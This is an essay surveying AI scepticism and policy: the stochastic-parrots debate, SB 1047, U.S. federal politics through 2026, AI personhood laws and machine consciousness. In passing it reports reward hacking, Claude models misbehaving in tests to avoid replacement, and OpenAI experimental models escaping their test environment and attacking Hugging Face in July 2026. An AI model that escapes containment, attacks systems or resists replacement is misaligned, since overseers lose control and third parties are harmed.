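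Forecasts about AI had also been poor for sixty years. The computer chess champion that Simon predicted, for example, arrived 30 years late. Anyone who remembered such forecasts had reason to discount a survey that put human-level AI around 2040. On this evidence, a funder in 2015 could sensibly have spent most of a safety budget on existing systems.

But poor forecasts are a reason for uncertainty in both directions. Neural networks succeeded sooner than Selman's colleagues had expected. Dafoe and Russell cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an expert can be wrong about what is close, but Dafoe and Russell chose it with hindsight, so it does not show how often such dismissals fail.

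*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by researchers at Google and elsewhere, greatly weakened Ng's objection that there was no useful work to do. It described five problems that people could investigate in ordinary learning systems. One was reward hacking, in which a machine earns its reward without doing the job, as when a cleaning robot covers up a mess instead of removing it. Others were avoiding damaging side effects and supervising a system that acts too often for people to check each step. X, Google's research company, told the White House that these were the right technical challenges. It remained uncertain how much of this work would apply to a machine far more capable than its supervisors.

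## The dispute over language models and its use in policy, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that was trained on 570 gigabytes of text and wrote fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. Critics now had a machine worth examining, which sceptics in the 2010s could fairly say did not exist. Some critics argued that a program that learns only from text cannot understand it, and others that no amount of training could produce anything like a human mind. By 2023 people were using such claims to argue both for and against regulation.

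### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument about understanding in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents that people use them to communicate. For example, a guest might say "It's cold in here" to get someone to shut a window, and a listener understands the words by working out that intent. A language model's training text contains only the words, which they called form, so Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the words mean.

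Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, and when A describes a new coconut catapult, vague praise is enough. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

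Searle had assumed that his Chinese Room gave perfect answers. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, so their argument combines a mind claim with a capability claim. They tried the bear message on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and got no useful advice. Later models can give useful advice, which counts against the capability claim but not against the mind claim.

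Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to training on form alone and accepted that a system might learn meaning if its data also linked words to the world. Today's assistants also learn from images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code, so the argument no longer applies exactly to them.

Critics also attacked the argument itself. According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), if understanding means linking words to intents, and the data contains no intents, the system fails by definition, before anyone tests it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to treating understanding as a single thing. It argues that text is enough for learning how concepts relate to one another, but that acting in the world also takes motor skills.

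*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers experimental evidence. A language model represents a word such as "dog" as a long list of numbers, and a vision model represents a photograph of a dog as a different list. Researchers have found that a linear transformation can convert one kind of list into the other fairly well, although neither model learned from the other's data. Text therefore seems to carry much information about how similar things in the world are to each other. A defender of the octopus argument could reply that researchers usually need some matched words and pictures to find the transformation, and the octopus has none.

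### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about practical harm, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used the octopus argument as a premise. They called a language model a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance), describing it as a system that stitches together word sequences according to their probabilities "without any reference to meaning". As further evidence, they cited experiments in which models did worse once researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions.

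Most of the paper concerns harms and dangers that were already visible. It cites an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, produced 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. (Google researchers later calculated that the true figure was about 88 times smaller.) Text from the internet overrepresents young people and rich countries, and it contains abuse and stereotypes that a model can repeat and amplify. Extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with invented sympathisers. Attackers could extract personal information from a model's training data.

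Fluency was itself a danger, because readers trust text that reads well. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after a program translated his "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them" in Hebrew. Bar-Hillel had worried about this kind of error in 1960, when a translation makes sense but is wrong.

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could document, to imagine how a project might fail before starting it, and to consider watermarks that would identify machine-written text. They called work on systems that imitate people a "bright line" that developers should not cross without understanding the consequences.

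Few of these recommendations depend on whether models understand language. A model that did could still leak an address, repeat a slur or use too much electricity. The premise that models do not understand language matters mainly to the warning that readers will see intentions where there are none, and to the complaint that researchers were wasting effort on beating tests of understanding.

The premise made one danger look smaller. Bender and colleagues mention that people might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", and their example is advice on avoiding tax. They assume users would know the answers were "not credible" and would treat them only as clues to what was in the training data. That assumption was reasonable for GPT-3, which often made things up. But the danger grows as answers become reliable, and developers now test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

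Two of the paper's authors also lost their jobs at Google over it, according to VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of Stochastic Parrots remain, say researchers*. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over whether to withdraw the paper, and Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell two months later. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. The episode shows that arguments about a product's limits can threaten the company that sells it, which complicates the common suspicion that scepticism about AI serves the industry.

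### A proof that learning cannot produce a human-like mind

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accepted that human thought is a kind of computation, but offered a mathematical proof that building a human-like system by machine learning is *intractable*. The work needed to solve an intractable problem grows so fast with the problem's size that no computer can keep up, as in Lighthill's combinatorial explosion.

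They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her program only has to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*, then the program *A* must satisfy

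Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* measures the complexity of the situations. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. With two behaviours, one of them human-like, chance is 1/2, so a program that was right 51% of the time would pass. The proof then runs as follows.

1. Take a different problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable, under standard assumptions, in 2022. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
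2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it these examples in place of her data on people, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples.
3. If the best program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If it does not, none exists. Dr. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so she cannot have such a method.

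Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They said the systems appeared to succeed because people had not tested them critically enough.

The error is in step 2, as Guerzhoy (2024) showed in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof requires the method to work on examples from almost any source, but Dr. Ingenia needs it to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people playing chess nearly always follow the rules. Some sources are unlearnable, such as codes designed to be impossible to reverse, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them.

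Guerzhoy illustrated the mistake by replacing human behaviour with image recognition. The proof would then show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" and would have to account for a learning program's built-in biases towards some patterns over others, which can make a hard problem easy.

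This objection defeats the proof as published, though it does not show that learning will succeed, and Guerzhoy does not say that it does. But even a valid proof would have offered little reassurance about safety, because it concerns resemblance to people, and a program could behave very unlike a person and still be good at breaking into computers.

The theorem seems not to have influenced any decision about regulation. Van Rooij and Guest were mainly trying to change how psychologists work. They warn colleagues in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that research based on AI models will never adequately replace understanding human thought.

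### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in response to GPT-4. The letter, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

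The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, and DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected. The statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but accused it of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds". It said that the harms of AI are already here and follow from what people and corporations do, and it called for rules on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

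Their view of language models fits this demand well, because if a model means nothing by what it writes, the company that deploys it must answer for the text. The same view gives no reason to oppose a pause, which would also have restrained companies. The disagreement was largely about priorities and who was setting them. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She feared that warnings about the future would draw attention away from present problems, although a later experiment found little sign of this among the public.

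Mitchell also complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". She was right, and anyone drafting a law would have had to specify how to measure this. No major laboratory stopped training.

### Andreessen and Marcus

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, drew the opposite political conclusion from a similar view of machines. Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that he wrote his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, meaning that it attributes to a machine something that only living things can have. On this view, AI is no more likely to decide to kill people than a toaster is to decide to burn the house down. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he wrote that AI does not want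 anything or have goals "because it's not alive".

Samuel had told Wiener much the same in 1960. Häggström's reply to Searle, that a chess program pursues goals without feeling anything, applies to Andreessen too. Toasters are a poor comparison because they do not choose between actions.

Andreessen had other reasons for opposing regulation. He argued that established companies would use it to shut out competitors, that existing laws already cover people who commit crimes with AI, and that the greatest risk was China winning "global AI dominance". None of these arguments depends on what machines can feel or want. But his claim about life meant that he did not have to weigh the danger of losing control of the machines against the danger of losing to China.

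Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, strongly doubted language models and wanted far more oversight than Andreessen did. He had argued for years that neural networks trained on data alone would remain unreliable at reasoning and facts, and that researchers should combine them with symbolic methods. His claim was about one kind of machine, and he expected other kinds to do better. He signed the pause letter, and in May 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He compared the new systems to bulls in a china shop, powerful and hard to control. He asked for safety reviews like those for new medicines before wide release, an agency to monitor systems after release, and money for safety research.

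Marcus treated unreliability as a danger in itself, because companies were already giving unreliable systems to millions of people. His case for oversight would have been weaker if the systems had been more trustworthy. But it did not depend on the systems being unintelligent, since a capable system that nobody can control also justifies oversight. A legislator could therefore accept his recommendations without deciding who was right about the future of neural networks.

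### What legislators heard

In September 2023 Bender told members of Congress at a roundtable to say "automation" instead of "AI", and to ask who was automating what and who would be accountable. In this case, doubt that machines have minds supported protection for workers.

Andreessen's firm stated in evidence to a House of Lords committee on language models that recent advances had "resolved" the problem that nobody can see how AI models reach their conclusions. Researchers had not solved this problem. The claim was a false reassurance about how well people understand AI models, and it was more misleading about safety than anything in the debate over whether language models are "stochastic parrots".

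The committee reported in February 2024 that existential risks would almost certainly not appear within three years, and "highly likely not within the next decade". It did not call them impossible. Like the White House in 2016, it based its priorities on a forecast of when such risks might appear.

### California's SB 1047

The most important fight over these questions concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through an attack on infrastructure.

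Opponents gave several kinds of reason, which are easy to confuse.

| Reason for opposing the bill | Who gave it | Does it claim that machines cannot do something? |
|---|---|---|
| It would slow innovation and drive companies out of California, and the federal government should act instead | OpenAI | No |
| It would hurt universities, small companies and developers who share their models freely | The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li | No |
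| It neglected demonstrated harms, such as deepfakes and discrimination, for hypothetical ones | Representative Zoe Lofgren | No, it concerns evidence and priorities |
| Fears of extinction are an illusion, and lawmakers should regulate uses of AI instead of research | Yann LeCun of Meta | Partly |

LeCun came closest to an impossibility argument. He told the *Financial Times* in May 2024 that language models would never reason and plan as people do. But he thought other designs would eventually reach human-level intelligence, and he was working on them. He also objected to the bill on the practical ground that developers would stop sharing technology if they were liable for what others did with it.

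Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who feared that the systems would become too capable. Marcus also supported it, although he thought existing systems were not capable enough. He thought the final version was weak but still wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

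The governor's stated reasons contain no claim about what machines cannot do. If anything, the warning about small models implies that they are more capable than the bill assumed. Industry pressure probably mattered more than the governor acknowledged in the message, but that pressure was also mostly about cost and competition. Sceptics such as LeCun may have made it more respectable to oppose the bill, but the companies had strong reasons to oppose it anyway.

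The veto delayed regulation by about a year. Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same senator. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not include the audits.

### The federal government, 2023 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration's arguments were about competition. The replacement order aimed to remove barriers to American dominance in AI, and Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

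In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no company's model had begun to improve itself and outpace the others. The record so far could not show that this would never happen. The administration's AI plan, published a month earlier, had described the inner workings of advanced AI systems as "poorly understood" and recommended research on controlling them.

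Trump made the bluntest denial on 14 September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development and Altman and Elon Musk had echoed him. In July, OpenAI's experimental models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In six posts on his own social network, Trump called it a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", as quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He compared the warnings to those about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia.

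Trump argued that limits on AI would please only China and would bankrupt the companies asking for them, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He did not say that machines lack goals, consciousness or the ability to do harm. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the risks a hoax. The nearest thing to a technical authority in the article is Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump by telephone that there was too much alarm. Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that a slowdown would affect.

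The language softened within weeks. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, the *Washington Examiner* reported. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

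Trump came to acknowledge the danger, but his main objection to regulation did not change. This suggests that the word "hoax" had supported the argument about China but was not its source. Even if a philosopher had persuaded him in September that machines can pursue goals without being alive, the policy would probably not have changed.

### Scepticism without a limit on machines

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how soon society will feel the effects of AI. They argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace more than the abilities of the models. Their scepticism does not depend on claims about what machines cannot do. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate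 AI research, though they do not assume that this would end in superintelligence.

They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, and open-ended tasks, where progress is slower. This claim is about present performance, and new results could refute it. They want governments to reform their institutions, and they describe society's resilience, its ability to absorb and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

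This position avoids the weakness of the arguments from Samuel to Andreessen, because no new machine ability would overturn it. It also gives officials something to do now.

Slow adoption limits the damage that AI can do through the institutions that use it, but it gives much less protection against a system that acts on its own, or against a criminal who adopts new tools faster than a hospital does. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but the models that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone there to adopt them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan can answer that this is why resilience matters, since a well-defended network is harder for anyone to attack. Whether that is enough depends on whether defenders can improve as fast as the models do, and the slowness of institutions is a reason to doubt that they can.

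## Claims that machines cannot feel, and what the public fears

The politicians who fought over AI regulation from 2023 argued mostly about cost, competition and timing, and hardly mentioned machine minds. Other institutions have had to take a position on whether machines have minds, usually because somebody proposed giving a machine rights or duties. Institutions that refused have tended to mix the claim that machines do not or cannot feel with the argument that people must remain responsible for what machines do. The second argument could be right even if machines had feelings.

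### Electronic persons in Europe

The European Parliament (2017) passed a resolution on robotics asking the European Commission to consider several ways of paying for damage that robots cause, including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund whose contributors would get limited liability. The last, long-term option was to treat the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This did not imply that robots feel anything, since companies have no feelings and can already be sued. Parliament also said that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

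Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter in March 2018 against giving robots a new legal status, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). More than 150 experts had signed by April, when Euronews (2018) quoted the letter as calling the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The signatories thought that science fiction had distorted Parliament's view of robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* explains that the status would have shifted responsibility from a robot's owner or manufacturer to the robot. The signatories also argued that a company is a legal person only because natural persons represent and direct it, as UP' Magazine reported.

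That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Parliament wanted a public register naming the people who paid into each robot's fund. A better objection is that manufacturers with limited liability have less reason to be careful. Either way, the dispute was about who pays. The Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself wrote that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

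### Google's answer to Blake Lemoine

In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that the company's conversational language model, LaMDA, was sentient, or able to feel. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, wrote that if AI researchers agreed on anything, it was that Lemoine was wrong. ABC7 News' *No, Google's AI is not sentient* described such systems as essentially finding patterns and predicting the next words. Margaret Mitchell and Gary Marcus, who disagree about much else, both rejected Lemoine's claim.

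Google's spokesman denied only that "today's conversational models" are sentient, and allowed that some researchers were considering the long-term possibility, Michigan Public (2022) reported. Google dismissed Lemoine in July, saying that he had persistently broken employment and data security policies, Khushi (2022) reported for Reuters. The company also called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

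Lemoine's evidence was poor because he relied on what LaMDA wrote about itself, and a model trained on human text will write about feelings whether it has any or not. But some of the replies were not much better. Google pointed out that hundreds of its staff had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had thought it seemed alive, which is also evidence from impressions. Another reply, "it predicts the next word", describes the task a model learns to do but doesn't establish what happens inside the model when it does that task.

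### American laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American law denying personhood to AI in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. The law also denies personhood to nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) reviewed the hearings and found that legislators were mainly worried about rights for nature and animals. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had brought the issue to her. A senator who supported the bill said he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". Nichols also told colleagues about a planned brothel in Texas whose robots were about to receive workers' rights, one of several stories that Liebman considers apocryphal.

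Utah followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024), which forbids courts, agencies and the legislature to recognise legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, bodies of water, atmospheric gases, weather and plants. The sponsor had environmental campaigners in mind, and several residents who testified against the bill wanted legal rights for nature, including the Great Salt Lake. In May 2025, a court dismissed a challenge to the law.

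Neither law mentions consciousness. Idaho's explicitly preserves the personhood of corporations, so the state's legislators cannot have believed that only beings with feelings can be legal persons. They wanted to stop nonhuman things from gaining the same rights as people, and AI was almost an afterthought.

Later bills are about AI itself. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted bills in 12 states by September 2026, four of which had become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Liebman points out that North Dakota dropped the prohibition before passing its bill and only defined the word "person". Tennessee's sponsors cited robot chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). They had also wanted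 the law to state that AI is not "life", but the version that took effect in April 2026 only excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person", according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. In Oklahoma, a bill passed the House by 94 to 2 in March 2026 but was not among the four enacted by September. Its sponsor thought AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

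The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* makes the strongest claim about machine minds. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and forbid anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. According to AI Frontiers, the sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has based his argument on the doctrine that God made only humans in his image, and expects AI to be "forever and always" non-sentient.

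Yet most of Claggett's bill is about responsibility. Owners and users would be responsible for harm that an AI system causes, and developers for defects in its design. Owners would have to supervise systems that could endanger the public and report deaths and serious injuries to the authorities. They could not escape liability by labelling a system "aligned". These rules would work equally well without the clause on sentience. The bill also defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviour that no human programmed, though it never uses the term again. Whoever drafted that definition did not think that a machine without feelings must be predictable.

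The bill had not left its House committee by August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, and it lapses if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year. Trau (2026) wrote in November, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, that AI rules were unlikely to pass in time. In Kentucky, a Democratic legislator, Adrielle Camuel, has announced a bill based on responsibility alone. It would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

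Critics call such laws premature. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that they close the question permanently, which is an exaggeration because a legislature can repeal its own statutes. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of the bills, reports that many are worded almost identically and that legislators heard little from experts on consciousness. It also doubts that the bills will protect children, since a child can become attached to a chatbot however the law classifies it.

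Whether legal personhood would make AI safer is a separate dispute. Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, reported that some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to take legal action against the AI itself, as well as the company, when something goes wrong. AI Frontiers describes work by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that an AI agent able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose by breaking the law. But such an agent could also use its property to gain power over people. Neither argument requires the agent to feel anything, so knowing for certain that machines cannot feel would not settle whether to ban legal personhood for AI.

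### Suleyman, Anthropic and the Pope

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* in August 2025. He predicted that within two or three years companies could build "seemingly conscious AI", with a memory, a personality and a convincing account of its own feelings. He wrote that there was "zero evidence" that existing systems were conscious, but he worried mainly that people would believe AI was conscious anyway, become dependent on it and campaign for its rights. He wanted companies to stop designing products that claim to have feelings. Because this advice is meant to protect people, it would be reasonable even for someone unsure whether machines can be conscious. Three months later Suleyman went further, telling CNBC that only biological beings can be conscious.

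Anthropic took the opposite approach. In April 2025 it announced research on *model welfare*, the question of whether an AI system's interests might matter morally. That August it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In November it promised to keep a copy of every model it had publicly released. The company does not claim that Claude feels, and calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain".

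Suleyman called the study of model welfare "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He has a point, because a company that publicly asks whether its product suffers will encourage some customers to think that it does. But Anthropic's measures are inexpensive, and one of them, a promise to preserve models, has a safety purpose. In tests, Claude models had sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced. If a model acts as though it wants to survive, promising to preserve it may make it easier to retire, whether or not it feels anything.

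On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. Claggett, who also reasons from Christian belief, wants the law to declare what machines are. The Pope's warning is about people who might stop taking responsibility, so new evidence about machine consciousness would not refute it.

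### Whether consciousness depends on life

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), by Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes the best current case that computers will not be conscious. Seth begins by separating intelligence from consciousness, since the two may not go together in general. It is natural to expect a very intelligent machine to be conscious because they go together in people.

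Seth then questions whether the brain is a computer. The same program can run on many different machines, because what a computer does is separable from what it is made of. A brain can't be divided so cleanly, because its activity continually alters the cells that produce it, and those cells also have to keep themselves alive. He thinks the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the state of the body, such as its heartbeat and blood chemistry, and that emotion and the sense of self grow out of this regulation. If so, experience may depend on being a living thing that has to maintain itself, and a program that only simulates this maintenance would feel nothing.

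Seth does not present this as a proof. Every conscious being we know of is alive, but that does not show that only living things can be conscious. Until computers began playing chess in the 1950s, only living things played it. His account explains why consciousness might have evolved in creatures with bodies to look after, but it is less clear why nothing else could be conscious. Seth thinks conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains and living things.

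In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Science of Consciousness* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues adopt the opposite working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness. They then ask what each leading scientific theory of consciousness would require of a machine, and list 14 "indicator properties". According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it enters a central store of limited capacity that broadcasts it to many specialised systems. A machine with such a store would have some of the 14 properties. Others concern feedback within perception, the monitoring of one's own mental states, and the pursuit of goals with a body.

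Butlin and colleagues examined how AI systems are built instead of asking them how they feel, and so avoided Lemoine's mistake. They concluded that no AI system of 2023 was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with their 14 indicators of consciousness. Their method can't give an exact probability that a system is conscious, because nobody knows how many indicators are enough. A machine could even have all 14 and feel nothing, if Seth is right or Searle's Chinese Room argument is sound.

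The two sides therefore disagree less about the chatbots of 2023 than about systems that could come later. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the question, so neither has good reason to be confident.

Confidently denying that machines can feel risks cruelty on an enormous scale, because software is easy to copy and a company that failed to recognize suffering in one system could repeat the mistake with a billion copies. This is why Thomas Metzinger, who had fought to keep long-term risks in the EU's guidelines, has called for a moratorium on research that could produce sentient AI.

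Confidently claiming that machines can feel carries risks for people. Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino warned in *Illusions of AI consciousness* (2025) that a society that gave AI systems a right to survive might find it harder to shut down a dangerous one. Someone could also create millions of copies of a system and claim a vote for each. A manufacturer could blame a machine for harm that the manufacturer's engineers should have prevented, which Nevejans and Camuel wanted to avoid.

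Some precautions make sense whether or not machines can feel. A laboratory can keep a copy of a retired model, or study its internal states, without giving up the power to switch it off. But standard methods of safety research, such as testing a system by deceiving it, confining it and altering its goals, would be harder to defend if the system could suffer. The question of machine feeling therefore affects preparedness, because a firm answer either way would change what researchers think they may do.

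### Feeling machines and frightening ones

Psychologists have tested whether people find a machine more disturbing when they think it has a mind. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner distinguished two parts of having a mind in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012). *Experience* is the capacity to feel things such as hunger or fear. *Agency* is the capacity to plan and act.

In one of their experiments, people watched a video of a robot either from the front, where it had a humanlike face, or from behind, where they saw its wiring. Those who saw the face were more uneasy, apparently because it made the robot seem more able to feel. In another, some people read that a supercomputer could feel, others that it could plan ahead and control itself, and others that it was an ordinary computer. Those who read that it could feel were the most unnerved.

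Later experiments support the general finding. Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler (2017) showed 92 people a virtual-reality scene in which two characters had an emotional conversation. Viewers found it eeriest when they believed a computer was producing the conversation by itself. Markus Appel and colleagues (2020) described robots to participants as tools, agents or beings with feelings, and participants found the robots with feelings eeriest.

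If these results hold outside the laboratory, telling people that machines cannot feel should make machines seem less creepy to them. But it would ease the wrong worry, because a machine's ability to plan matters far more to safety than its ability to feel, and planning disturbed people less. The experiments measured unease about a robot or a computer character, though, and did not ask whether people feared a catastrophe or wanted new laws.

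### What people believe and what they want done

How many people attribute experience to AI depends heavily on the question asked. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans how far ChatGPT was capable of having experiences, and 67% allowed at least some possibility that it was. More frequent users attributed more experience to it. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues asked a national sample of American adults in 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient, and only about one in five said yes.

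Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public similar questions about the future. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. The public also gave a higher chance that such AI would never exist, 25% compared with the researchers' 10%.

Anthis and colleagues also found that in 2023, 69% of Americans supported banning sentient AI and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. The slightly higher support for banning sentient AI fits the laboratory findings. But if only a fifth of adults thought that any AI was sentient, at least 43% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI without believing this, so most of the demand for restrictions must have come from something other than that belief.

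In 2025, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. People gave these answers before OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

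Much of this concern is about everyday life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. It found that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI, while campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Mitchell and other critics of the 2023 pause letter feared that warnings about extinction would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

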